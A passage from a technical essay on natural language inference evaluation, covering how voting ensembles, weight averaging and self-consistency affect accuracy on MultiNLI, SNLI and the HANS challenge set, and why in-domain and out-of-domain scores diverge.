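If run B had instead given 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, each label would have one vote. With three labels, an odd number of runs can still tie, so the team needs a tie-breaking rule, such as following the run with the best development accuracy. It could also use the plain average, which almost never ties. Here the average is 0.30, 0.47 and 0.23, so the prediction would be neutral.

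Researchers use the word "voting" loosely. *Improving BERT Fine-Tuning via Self-Ensemble and Self-Distillation* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) calls one of its systems "voted BERT", but that system adds up probabilities instead of counting votes.

### Five independent voters

Suppose five runs label a pair independently, and each is right with probability p. At least three of them are right with probability

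10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.7, this is 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837, so the vote is right 84% of the time. For p = 0.3, it is right only 16% of the time. With 11 voters, the figures are 92% and 8%. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published the general result that a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict if its jurors are independent and each is right more than half the time.

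With three labels, wrong votes can split, so the correct label sometimes wins with less than half of the votes, as long as it gets more than either wrong label. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, with enough repeated answers from a language model, the correct answer is almost certain to beat a less likely wrong answer and lose to a more likely one. The same argument applies to training runs, so a vote over many runs almost certainly returns the label that the training procedure produces most often for that pair.

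### Why shared errors shrink the gain

Voting raises accuracy from 70% to 84% if every pair is equally hard and the runs fail independently. At the other extreme, every run gets the same 70% of pairs right, so the vote also scores 70%.

Copies of BERT are much closer to the second case. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' models got the same 6,526 of MultiNLI's 9,815 matched development pairs right, and all 100 got another 526 wrong. Voting among these models can't change those results, so the accuracy of a vote must lie between 6,526/9,815 = 66.5% and 9,289/9,815 = 94.6%. Averaging the models' probabilities has the same lower limit but can exceed the upper one. For example, if one run gives the correct label 0.40 and a wrong label 0.45, and another gives the correct label 0.40 and the other wrong label 0.45, both runs are wrong but their average is right.

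A tighter limit is that voting cannot beat the runs' average accuracy by more than the rate at which two runs disagree. A vote can correct a run's error only where that run disagrees with the winning label. Because the winning label is the most common one, a random run disagrees with it no more often than with another random run. McCoy and colleagues' models disagreed on 6.9% of pairs and averaged about 84% accuracy, so a vote could reach at most about 91%.

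Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, express this limit as the disagreement rate divided by the average error rate. This ratio is the largest share of errors that voting could remove. For the 100 BERT models it is 6.9/16, or about 0.43. The researchers also fine-tuned 25 versions of BERT, each with its own pretraining seed, on seven GLUE tasks. The ratio was below 1 on every task, and voting helped little. They found larger gains for methods such as random forests, where the individual models disagree more.

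Voting can change somewhat more predictions when the models have different pretraining seeds, which raised disagreement on MultiNLI from 6.4% to 9.9% of pairs in Sellam and colleagues' experiment.

In principle, voting can also increase the error rate. Suppose three models are each wrong on 10% of pairs. The vote is always right if their errors never coincide, but it is wrong on 15% of pairs if each error is shared by exactly two models. *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble* (2021) gives the worst-case error rate for an odd number of voters m with an average error rate of p as 2mp/(m + 1), which approaches 2p as m grows.

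Theisen and colleagues proved that voting cannot be less accurate than the runs are on average if the ensemble meets a condition they call competence. Roughly, among pairs that close to half of the runs get wrong, those that fewer than half get wrong must be at least as common as those that more than half get wrong, however widely "close" is defined. The condition held on the tasks they checked, which were ordinary test sets rather than challenge sets.

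### Why a vote can lose on challenge sets

The competence condition fails on parts of HANS. McCoy and colleagues' 100 models averaged 19% accuracy on the pairs that swap subject and object. A vote of all 100 gets a pair right only if at least 50 of them do. If the vote gets a share s of the pairs right, those pairs alone contribute at least 0.5s to the average accuracy. The vote can therefore score at most 0.19/0.5 = 38%, while the best single run scored 66%.

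The table applies the same calculation to other non-entailed pairs. The last column gives the expected score of a five-run vote if the model labels every pair in a category correctly in the same share of runs.

| Non-entailed HANS pairs | Average run (%) | Best run (%) | Upper limit for a vote of all 100 (%) | Expected five-run vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19 | 66 | 38 | 5 |
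| Relative clause | 33 | 67 | 66 | 20 |
| Prepositional phrase | 41 | 76 | 82 | 33 |
| Conjunction | 45 | 72 | 90 | 41 |
| Noun inside the subject | 12 | 35 | 24 | 1 |
| Clause under a verb such as "said" | 17 | 42 | 34 | 4 |

The "noun inside the subject" category contains pairs such as "The managers near the scientist shouted" and "The scientist shouted", where the first sentence does not entail the second. An average run gets 12% of these pairs right, while a vote of five runs would get about 1%.

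The same arithmetic makes voting help on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, because most runs label most of them correctly. An ensemble can therefore raise accuracy in domain and lower it on a challenge set. The 38% limit does not apply to averaging the runs' probabilities, since a few runs that give the right label a very high probability can outweigh many that are nearly undecided. How often that happens depends on the probabilities, which McCoy and colleagues do not report.

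They published the weights of all 100 models, so a direct test would need no new training. The closest existing experiment is in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), which trained RoBERTa-large on SNLI, MultiNLI and two other NLI data sets and compared a single model with two ensembles of three models.

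| Test set | One RoBERTa-large (%) | Three RoBERTa-large (%) | BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| MultiNLI | 90.4 | 90.6 | 90.2 |
| HANS | 79.6 | 77.5 | 80.1 |
| Misleading word patterns (about 370 pairs) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| Synonyms and antonyms (about 9,900 pairs) | 94.9 | 95.4 | 95.7 |

Voting over three copies of RoBERTa scored slightly higher than a single model on SNLI and MultiNLI but 2.1 points lower on HANS, which the derivation suggests can happen. The evidence is weak, however. The single-model scores are medians of three runs, and Liu, Zheng and colleagues do not give the scores of the ensemble's members, which may have been poor on HANS. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, single RoBERTa-large runs had a standard deviation of about one point on HANS. The drop on misleading word patterns is only seven pairs.

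RoBERTa-large is also a less suitable test case than BERT-base. Its overall HANS score of 79.6% means it got at least 59% of the non-entailed pairs right, so a vote should help in some categories and hurt in others. Only separate scores for each category would show this.

The mixed ensemble did better on HANS than the three copies of RoBERTa, probably because different models make different mistakes. A second experiment by Liu, Zheng and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained three BERT-base models, each with less weight on training examples that can be solved with one shortcut. The shortcuts were word overlap, reading only the hypothesis, and sentence length. The three models scored 69.2%, 65.7% and 56.9% on HANS individually and 72.5% combined. The ensemble's MultiNLI accuracy of 84.5% was also slightly above that of its best member.

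### Gains on SNLI

Before BERT, most leading SNLI papers reported results for both a single model and an ensemble. The table gives test accuracy for five networks from 2017 to 2019. The last column compares the ensemble's parameter count with that of one model.

| Network | Single (%) | Ensemble (%) | Gain (points) | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiMPM | 87.5 | 88.8 | 1.3 | 4 times |
| DIIN | 88.0 | 88.9 | 0.9 | about 4 times |
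| CAFE | 88.5 | 89.3 | 0.8 | 3.7 times |
| DR-BiLSTM | 88.5 | 89.3 | 0.8 | 6 times |
| MIMN | 88.3 | 89.3 | 1.0 | 4 times |

The best and worst single models score one percentage point apart, and voting adds about that much to each model's score. On about 9,800 test pairs, a gain of 0.8 points is nearly 80 more correct answers.

In *Multi-turn Inference Matching Network for Natural Language Inference* (MIMN), Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained the same network with four seeds and averaged the probabilities, which raised accuracy from 88.3% to 89.3%. Removing the memory component, which they present as a central part of the design, lowered the single model's accuracy by 0.8 points, so averaging added slightly more than the memory did.

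In *DR-BiLSTM*, Ghaeini, Hasan and colleagues (2018) used a more elaborate ensemble. Their model encodes each sentence after processing the other. They chose from six copies with different seeds and three variants of the design, keeping the combination with the best development accuracy for each ensemble size. The best overall had six members, combining the three variants with three of the copies. They also used development performance to set each member's weight.

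Ghaeini and colleagues found that weighted averaging beat majority voting on both the development and test sets. Plain averaging did not improve development accuracy with two or three models, so they never tried it with six. MIMN's one-point gain suggests that they gave up on it too soon.

Choosing the ensemble's members is another round of model selection, and nine networks allow 84 sets of six. There is no sign that this selection inflated the result here, since the ensemble led the single model by 0.5 points on the development set used to choose it and by 0.8 on the test set.

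Ghaeini and colleagues also ran a spell-checker on words in the development and test sets that their model had not seen in training. This raised the single model's score from 88.5% to 88.9%, the same as DIIN's ensemble. Preprocessing, like voting, can therefore account for some of the difference in scores between two designs.

### BERT and the GLUE tables

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base with four seeds. Summing the four models' probabilities raised SNLI accuracy from 90.7% to 91.2%, and MultiNLI accuracy from 84.6% to 85.3% on matched data and from 83.3% to 84.4% on mismatched data. The 0.7-point gain on matched data removes about 5% of the errors, far below the theoretical limit of 43%, so most runs must be wrong on many of the pairs where they disagree.

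Combining four runs is still better than keeping only the best one. The best of four should score only about 0.25 points above the average on the development set, and part of that lead is luck. However, using the ensemble requires running all four models on every input.

A larger model may be a better use of computing power than an ensemble. BERT-large has about three times as many parameters as BERT-base, so running one copy takes less computation than running four copies of BERT-base. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, BERT-large was 1.9 points more accurate on matched data and 10 points more accurate on HANS. On SNLI, however, Xu and colleagues' figures imply an accuracy of about 90.9% for an ordinary BERT-large, slightly below that of their four-model ensemble.

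The best-known GLUE results include both single models and ensembles. BERT's creators submitted a single model in 2018, after several restarts on the smaller tasks. RoBERTa's creators reported development results for single models, as medians of five runs, but used ensembles for their 2019 test results. In NLP-progress' MultiNLI list, the entries for XLNet (90.2% matched), MT-DNN (87.9%) and Snorkel MeTaL (87.6%) are labelled "ensemble", but the top entry, RoBERTa (90.8%), is not.

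A reader of the list would think that one RoBERTa model had beaten an XLNet ensemble, but both entries are ensembles. Zhou and colleagues' single RoBERTa-large runs averaged 90.0% on the matched development set, which is consistent with the RoBERTa entry being an ensemble. The gap between the best single model on the list, at 82.1%, and the ensembles above it also slightly overstates the progress in the models themselves.

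### Comparing ensembles with single models

An ensemble is a legitimate choice for someone who wants the most accurate labels and has the computing time to run several networks. It can also label new training data for a smaller model, as Liu, Zheng and colleagues did with theirs.

Ensembles also depend less on the random seed. If each run has a 70% chance of labeling a pair correctly, two single runs are both right or both wrong 58% of the time, compared with 73% for two independent five-run ensembles. On the swapped pairs in HANS, though, five-run ensembles would probably score close to zero each time.

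One argument for listing single models and ensembles in separate tables is that an ensemble of k models needs k times the training, storage and computing time. Another is that if only one of two teams uses voting, the comparison favours that team's design by up to about a point, which is more than many new designs add. A leaderboard that ranks systems can reasonably list single models and ensembles together if it marks the ensembles and shows their size, but a paper that claims a better architecture needs to compare single models with single models.

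For a fair comparison, two ensembles should have the same number of members, combine them in the same way and draw them from the same number of runs. The members' average score is worth reporting next to the ensemble's because the difference is the gain from voting. The best member's score is a poor substitute for that average because choosing the highest score inflates it.

A team that submits an ensemble should test the ensemble itself on challenge sets, rather than one of its members, because the ensemble's score on a set such as HANS may be far above or below the members' average.

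### Averaging weights instead of predictions

Weight averaging combines several sets of weights into one network:

θ̄ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_K)/K

Here each θ is the full list of weights from one run or checkpoint. The averaged network takes no more computation to run than a single model. But a network's predictions do not change in proportion to its weights, so the averaged network may behave quite differently from an average of the predictions.

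Averaging the weights of Xu and colleagues' four BERT runs worked nearly as well on MultiNLI as combining their predictions, scoring 85.1% on matched data and 84.2% on mismatched data. On SNLI, weight averaging added only 0.1 points.

It does not work for every set of runs. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took the five best and five worst of McCoy and colleagues' models on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. They then tested networks whose weights lay on a straight line between two models:

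αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

MultiNLI loss stayed low between two good models and between two bad ones, but it rose to a peak between a good model and a bad one, where accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs also fell. Averaging the weights of two runs with almost the same MultiNLI score can therefore produce a network that is worse than either. A team can catch this by checking the averaged network on its development set.

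Averaging checkpoints from one run avoids training several models. The best-known version is stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages weights saved at intervals during training. In *Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2023), Talman, Celikkanat and colleagues applied SWA to RoBERTa-base, using one checkpoint from each pass through the data. They also tested SWAG, an extension that estimates how much the weights vary, samples 20 sets of weights from that estimate and averages their predictions. The table shows means over five seeds, with MultiNLI results taken from its development sets.

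| Training data → test data | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | SWA (%) | SWAG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → SNLI | 90.80 | 91.47 | 91.59 |
| MultiNLI → matched | 86.53 | 87.60 | 87.76 |
| MultiNLI → mismatched | 86.31 | 87.34 | 87.51 |
| SNLI → MultiNLI matched | 77.31 | 79.67 | 79.33 |
| MultiNLI → SNLI | 82.84 | 84.15 | 84.45 |
| MultiNLI → SICK | 56.63 | 56.17 | 56.53 |

SWA's gain of about one point on MultiNLI is as large as that of many ensembles, and far too large to be due to the seed. SWA also improved transfer between SNLI and MultiNLI, which draw on different sources but had workers write the hypotheses in similar ways. It did not help on SICK, whose creators made the pairs by applying rules to image and video captions. Talman, Celikkanat and colleagues did not test SWA on HANS.

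Part of the gain from SWA may reflect a weak baseline. The baseline, an ordinary RoBERTa-base, scored 86.5% on matched data. Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained the same model on MultiNLI alone, without SWA, and got 87.4%, about the same as the baseline reached with SWA.

Other results are less favourable. Talman, Celikkanat and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found no clear improvement from SWA on several GLUE tasks. When Xu and colleagues averaged BERT's weights over every step of a single run, matched accuracy fell from 84.6% to 84.2%. Their average included early steps, when the model was still poor, which may explain the difference.

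Xu and colleagues had more success using such averages as a teacher. They trained the model to match both the correct labels and the predictions of its own recent versions. The resulting single model scored 85.3% on matched data and 84.3% on mismatched data, almost the same as their four-model ensemble.

### Voting over sampled answers

With large language models, voting usually means asking one model the same question several times and keeping the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. The weights stay the same, but the answers differ because the model generates text partly at random. The votes are counted the same way as votes from several training runs.

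Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, took 64 answers from each of two small models to each of 198 hard science questions. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other. Yet it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% and 66% of the questions, respectively, because the correct answer was not the most common one. Average accuracy still rose because these losses were small and voting produced large gains on a few other questions.

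Voting also fails when no sample contains the correct answer. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), votes over 16 answers were right 78.4% of the time, while the correct answer was among the 16 in 87.7% of cases.

Shared errors remain a problem for newer models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one mathematics test, the probability rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made wrong answers rarer, so voting still removed about a quarter of the remaining errors on that test, with reasoning on or off. Althoubi also tried seven ways of weighting answers by confidence, across eight models and five tests, and none reliably beat a plain majority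 vote.

Different models can make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on multiple-choice questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

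## Why in-domain and out-of-domain scores diverge

Models with almost the same accuracy on MultiNLI can differ by tens of points on parts of HANS because MultiNLI has very few pairs that would expose the difference. Only about one training pair in 1,500 contradicts the word-overlap shortcut, so always following it lowers in-domain accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Models of very different quality tend to rank similarly in and out of domain, but copies of one model mostly do not. Some training changes also raise out-of-domain accuracy while lowering in-domain accuracy.

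### A lower score is not a different ranking

Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on MultiNLI and 50%, 60% and 70% on another test set. Each loses 20 points, but the model with the highest MultiNLI score is still the best on the other set. Models can also do about as well on the new data as on the old but rank in a different order. The order matters to someone choosing between models, while the size of the drop matters to someone who wants to know how well a model will work on new data.

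In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large on MultiNLI 100 times, starting 20 times from each of five pretraining runs that differed only in their seed. The models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on matched data and between 83.8% and 84.7% on mismatched data, so the change of genre did not lower their accuracy. But the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The rank correlation between matched accuracy and accuracy on HANS was 0.07.

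Noise alone could explain the low correlation with mismatched accuracy. If real differences between models account for a share R₁ of the variance in one set of scores and R₂ in the other, then roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

In Zhou and colleagues' BERT-base runs, these shares were about 44% on matched data, 20% on mismatched data and 99% on HANS. Even if the models' true accuracies on matched and mismatched data were perfectly correlated, their scores would therefore have a correlation of only √(0.44 × 0.20) = 0.30. The 95% confidence interval around 0.11 runs from −0.10 to 0.31, so it just includes 0.30.

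For HANS, perfect correlation would produce an observed value of about 0.66, well above the interval of −0.14 to 0.27. The shares for BERT-base are a rough guide to BERT-large, but the gap is wide enough to conclude that matched accuracy is a poor predictor of which copy of BERT will do best on HANS.

### Changing the genre and removing a shortcut

MultiNLI's mismatched sets and HANS are both out-of-domain, but they test different things. The mismatched sets change the topics and vocabulary, for example from travel guides to fundraising letters, but many of the labels can still be predicted from the crowdworkers' writing habits, which stay the same.

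Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artefacts. In one SNLI example, a caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks. The worker wrote a contradiction using "not" ("A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks") and a neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose (she sells them to help provide for her family). *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest signs of contradiction for a model that sees only the hypothesis. That model's average confidence was 0.84 for contradiction, 0.62 for neutral and 0.58 for entailment.

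Such cues work almost as well in the mismatched genres, so a model that relies on them loses little when the genre changes.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found artefacts in LLM-written hypotheses as well as in SNLI's human-written ones. Hypothesis-only classifiers trained on one LLM's data did much better on other LLMs' data than on SNLI, so hypotheses from different LLMs seem to share artefacts that differ from SNLI's. A test set written by a different LLM from the one that wrote the training data may therefore be a weaker out-of-domain test than it appears.

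HANS makes a shortcut unreliable instead of changing the subject matter. McCoy and colleagues, who created HANS, counted the MultiNLI training pairs that support or contradict each of its three shortcuts. The lexical overlap counts include the subsequence counts, which include the constituent counts.

| Shortcut | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Share supporting, MultiNLI (%) | Share supporting, HANS (%) |
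|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89 | 50 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95 | 50 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95 | 50 |

HANS is harder than MultiNLI in other ways too. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on a sample of it, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in another study, although three linguists averaged 97%. But general difficulty would not make the models' errors so lopsided. The crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), while the four models that McCoy and colleagues tested got nearly all the entailed pairs right and mostly fewer than 10% of the non-entailed ones.

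### One hypothesis, two models

The two premises below, from the same paper, share the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge".

| Premise | Correct label | Model using overlap | Model using syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | entailment | entailment | entailment |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | non-entailment | entailment | non-entailment |

The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. A model that uses only overlap predicts entailment for both, because each premise contains every word of the hypothesis. A model that uses syntax has to recognise that both premises are passive, so the noun after "by" names the person who pays.

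Few MultiNLI pairs separate these two models. If the matched development set has the same proportion of contradicting pairs as the training set (261 in 392,702), it contains six or seven of them. A model that got them all wrong would lose 0.07 points, about a fifth of the standard error of its score.

The actual penalty for following overlap is even smaller. In 133 of the 261 contradicting pairs, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right without learning any syntax if it adds a second shortcut, treating a negation found only in the premise as a sign of contradiction. On HANS, a model that always followed overlap would score 50%, and one that handled syntax perfectly would score 100%.

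### Underspecification and conflict

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Their behavior on other data then depends on choices that in-domain accuracy does not constrain, such as the random seed. In the paper's experiment, models from the same pretraining run tended to score similarly on HANS, and even on mismatched data, but there was no clear sign of this on matched data.

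McCoy and colleagues' HANS paper has more direct evidence that MultiNLI doesn't determine which solution a model learns. They added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, about 8% of MultiNLI's size, and retrained BERT. The retrained model did very well on HANS, and its MultiNLI test accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 84.1% before. BERT can therefore learn a solution that works on both sets, but training on MultiNLI alone does little to favor it.

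Some of the retrained BERT's improvement carried over to a separate set of sentences that made comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, especially when the sentences were short. But the extra data could also teach new shortcuts. When McCoy and colleagues left out the entailed passives and kept the non-entailed ones, BERT got every entailed passive wrong, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means non-entailment.

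D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a structural conflict, in which a shortcut improves in-domain accuracy and the best in-domain model has to use it. In one of their examples, a skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect the doctors' judgement, which may be based on information missing from the photograph. A classifier that ignored the marks would be less accurate on the original data, but new patients' photographs may have no marks.

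Annotation artefacts can create a similar conflict in NLI. Suppose a model can work out the label for 80% of pairs and has to guess on the rest. Random guesses are right a third of the time, so its overall accuracy is 86.7%. If a word such as "not" points to the right label for 60% of the remaining pairs, using that cue raises in-domain accuracy to 92%, a gain of 5.3 points. On a test set where the cue is right for only 10% of those pairs, using it lowers accuracy to 82%, which is 4.7 points worse than guessing randomly on them.

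D'Amour and colleagues treat large differences between seeds as the sign of underspecification, because a structural conflict should give every copy of a model the same defect. But a shared defect doesn't prove that there is a structural conflict, since the training data may have provided too little signal for any copy to learn something better. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' BERT models failed on HANS's non-entailed passives, yet BERT learned to do well on HANS from extra data without losing accuracy on MultiNLI.

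### Across different models, the scores tend to rise together

The most extensive evidence that in-domain accuracy is a good guide to out-of-domain accuracy comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. When they plotted accuracy on ordinary test images against accuracy on newly collected ones, the models fell almost exactly on a line, with an R² of 0.997 for a newly collected version of a standard image set and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years (1 is a perfect fit). Accuracy fell on the new images, but the order of the models hardly changed. Changing the hyperparameters, the amount of training data or the length of training only moved a model along the line.

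The lines are straight only after each accuracy is converted with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. On this scale, the gap between matched and mismatched MultiNLI accuracy was about 0.035 for both DIIN in 2017 and the far more accurate RoBERTa in 2019. This is consistent with a straight line, though two systems are too few to establish one.

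Miller and colleagues did not test NLI models, but their theory suggests why HANS might behave differently. They model two classes as clouds of points around opposite centres. The shift rescales the distance between the centres by α, multiplies the spread by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier trained without knowledge of that direction,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

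With many dimensions, a random direction is unlikely to affect any particular classifier much, so all the classifiers lie near the same line. This argument fails if someone who knows the classifiers picks the direction to lower their scores. A challenge set like HANS is closer to that case, because McCoy and colleagues built it around shortcuts they expected NLI models to learn.

The linear relationship between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy also doesn't hold for some natural shifts. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a new hospital. Models with 95% in-domain accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% on the new hospital's images.

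Across models, HANS scores rise only after a threshold. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned ten models on MultiNLI three times each. The table lists each model's average scores in order of MultiNLI accuracy.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | MultiNLI matched development (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 64.5 | 50.0 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 | 72.3 | 51.0 |
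| BERT-small | 29.1 | 76.5 | 50.4 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 79.6 | 51.0 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 83.1 | 66.6 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| ALBERT-large | 17 | 85.1 | 70.6 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 85.9 | 72.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 87.5 | 73.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90.3 | 80.0 |

Between BERT-tiny and BERT-medium, MultiNLI accuracy rises by 15 points and HANS accuracy by one. Among models more accurate than BERT-medium, those with higher MultiNLI accuracy mostly do better on HANS too. Within each family, the large version scores higher than the base version, but size is only part of the explanation. ALBERT-base, which reuses the same weights in every layer, has a tenth of BERT-base's parameters and scores almost 13 points higher on HANS. RoBERTa-base slightly outscores BERT-large with about a third of the parameters.

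Fine-tuning details also matter. When Bhargava and colleagues trained BERT-base with their own code for four passes, it averaged 84% on MultiNLI, almost the same as in the table, and 69% on HANS, 15 points higher than in the table. They found that longer fine-tuning improved HANS scores, and they cite earlier work in which models took longer to learn MultiNLI's few HANS-like pairs. The batch size may also have differed.

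Previously published HANS scores for ordinary BERT-base ranged from 50.0% to 62.5%. A new method that gains ten points over one of those scores may therefore be no better than ordinary fine-tuning done well.

### Copies of one model fall into groups

The trend across models does not hold among copies of one model. Juneja and colleagues sorted the 100 BERT models from McCoy and colleagues into two groups by how much the MultiNLI loss rises along the straight line between two models' weights. The table shows each group's mean and standard deviation.

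| Group | Models | MultiNLI matched development (%) | HANS, non-entailed lexical overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 88 | 84.4 ± 0.2 | 30.1 ± 11.0 |
| Smaller | 12 | 83.9 ± 0.2 | 9.6 ± 3.3 |

In-domain accuracy partly reflects this difference. The half-point gap between the groups is much larger than the 0.07 points that the overlap shortcut should account for, so the smaller group must also do worse on ordinary pairs. Its best model scored about 84.2%, below the larger group's average, so a team that kept the best of several runs would usually avoid this group. But Juneja and colleagues formed the groups using the same development set they used to measure accuracy, which may exaggerate the gap.

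Avoiding the smaller group is not enough to find the best model for HANS, because lexical-overlap scores still vary widely within the larger group. Based on the group averages and sizes, group membership explains only about 30% of the variance in these scores across both groups.

Juneja and colleagues also found that different models do well on different parts of HANS. Among the 100 models, those with higher MultiNLI accuracy tended to do better on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs but worse on the non-entailed constituent pairs. They suggest that a model has to recognise phrases and clauses before it can wrongly assume that a premise entails them. A model that treats a sentence as an unordered set of words may avoid that mistake, so a high score on the constituent pairs can mean that a model has learned less syntax.

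RoBERTa models did not fall into clear groups, and they scored much better on the lexical-overlap pairs. The grouping may be specific to BERT or to models with less pretraining.

### When in-domain gains cost accuracy elsewhere

In-domain accuracy can also rise while out-of-domain accuracy falls. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues used the same tumour images as Miller and colleagues. They retrained only the last layer of ten pretrained networks, using ten seeds for each and between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the numbers of passes that gave higher in-domain accuracy gave lower accuracy on the new hospital's images. They also found inverse relations of varying strength on four of five other data sets.

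Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the inverse relation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy because of how they chose their models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse relation disappeared. The models formed a vertical line, with similar in-domain accuracy and very different out-of-domain accuracy. A study that first selects every model for its in-domain accuracy will produce the same line, whether or not there is a trade-off.

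They also proved, for a simple linear model, that adding a feature whose relation to the answer changes between domains can reduce the error in one domain and increase it in the other. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (*Accuracy on the wrong line*, 2024) found that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy negatively correlated. MultiNLI has many disputed labels, so this could happen there.

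For NLI, Teney and colleagues cite results from *Generalized but not Robust?*, in which Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa on SNLI in five ways. The debiasing method adjusts training to discount known biases. Filtering removes the 90% of training pairs that are easiest for simple classifiers. The out-of-domain average covers ten categories, three from HANS and the rest from stress tests and GLUE's diagnostic set. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, separate two of the HANS categories from the other eight categories in the average.

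| Training | SNLI test (%) | Out-of-domain average (%) | HANS subsequence and constituent (%) | Other eight categories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.6 | 61.7 | 25.0 | 70.9 |
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 87.8 | 63.3 | 30.2 | 71.6 |
| SNLI with altered copies | 87.2 | 63.1 | 29.6 | 71.5 |
| Debiasing | 81.8 | 63.4 | 30.7 | 71.6 |
| Filtering | 62.6 | 65.8 | 42.4 | 71.6 |

The ranking on SNLI is almost exactly reversed on the out-of-domain average. But filtering's lead over the other three methods comes entirely from the two HANS categories. On the other eight categories, all four methods do equally well, about 0.7 points above ordinary training.

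Filtering's SNLI score is also puzzling, because the filtered model scored 62.6% on SNLI but between 72% and 80% on the stress tests, where ordinary training scored well below its own SNLI result. Gokhale and colleagues may have tested the filtered model on filtered SNLI pairs, which would exaggerate the drop on SNLI. The other three methods still show a trade-off, losing between 1.8 and 7.8 points on SNLI and gaining about 1.5 points out of domain. These gains are small, and the scores come without any measure of variation across seeds.

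Reducing a model's reliance on artefacts does not always lower its in-domain accuracy. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, removing the debiasing method lowered SNLI accuracy by 0.20 points. That is less than the standard error on SNLI's test set, so debiasing did not detectably lower accuracy.

### Which pattern to expect

Teney and colleagues order the patterns by the size of the distribution shift. Under a mild shift, in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy rise together. Under a larger one, the two may be only weakly related or move in opposite directions, and under an extreme one, no model does well out of domain. The NLI results fit this ordering only partly, because all these patterns occur on a single dataset, HANS, where which pattern appears depends on how the models differ.

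| Relation between the two accuracies | When to expect it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both rise together | The shift is mild, or the models differ greatly in size or pretraining | MultiNLI matched and mismatched; BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on HANS |
| Similar in domain, far apart elsewhere | The training data fit several solutions equally well, and the models differ only in their seed | Copies of BERT on HANS |
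| Near chance elsewhere at any in-domain accuracy | The models have learned little beyond the shortcut | Small BERT models on HANS |
| One rises as the other falls | A shortcut helps in domain, and the training methods differ in how strongly they suppress it | RoBERTa trained on SNLI in different ways |

### Do out-of-domain test sets agree with each other?

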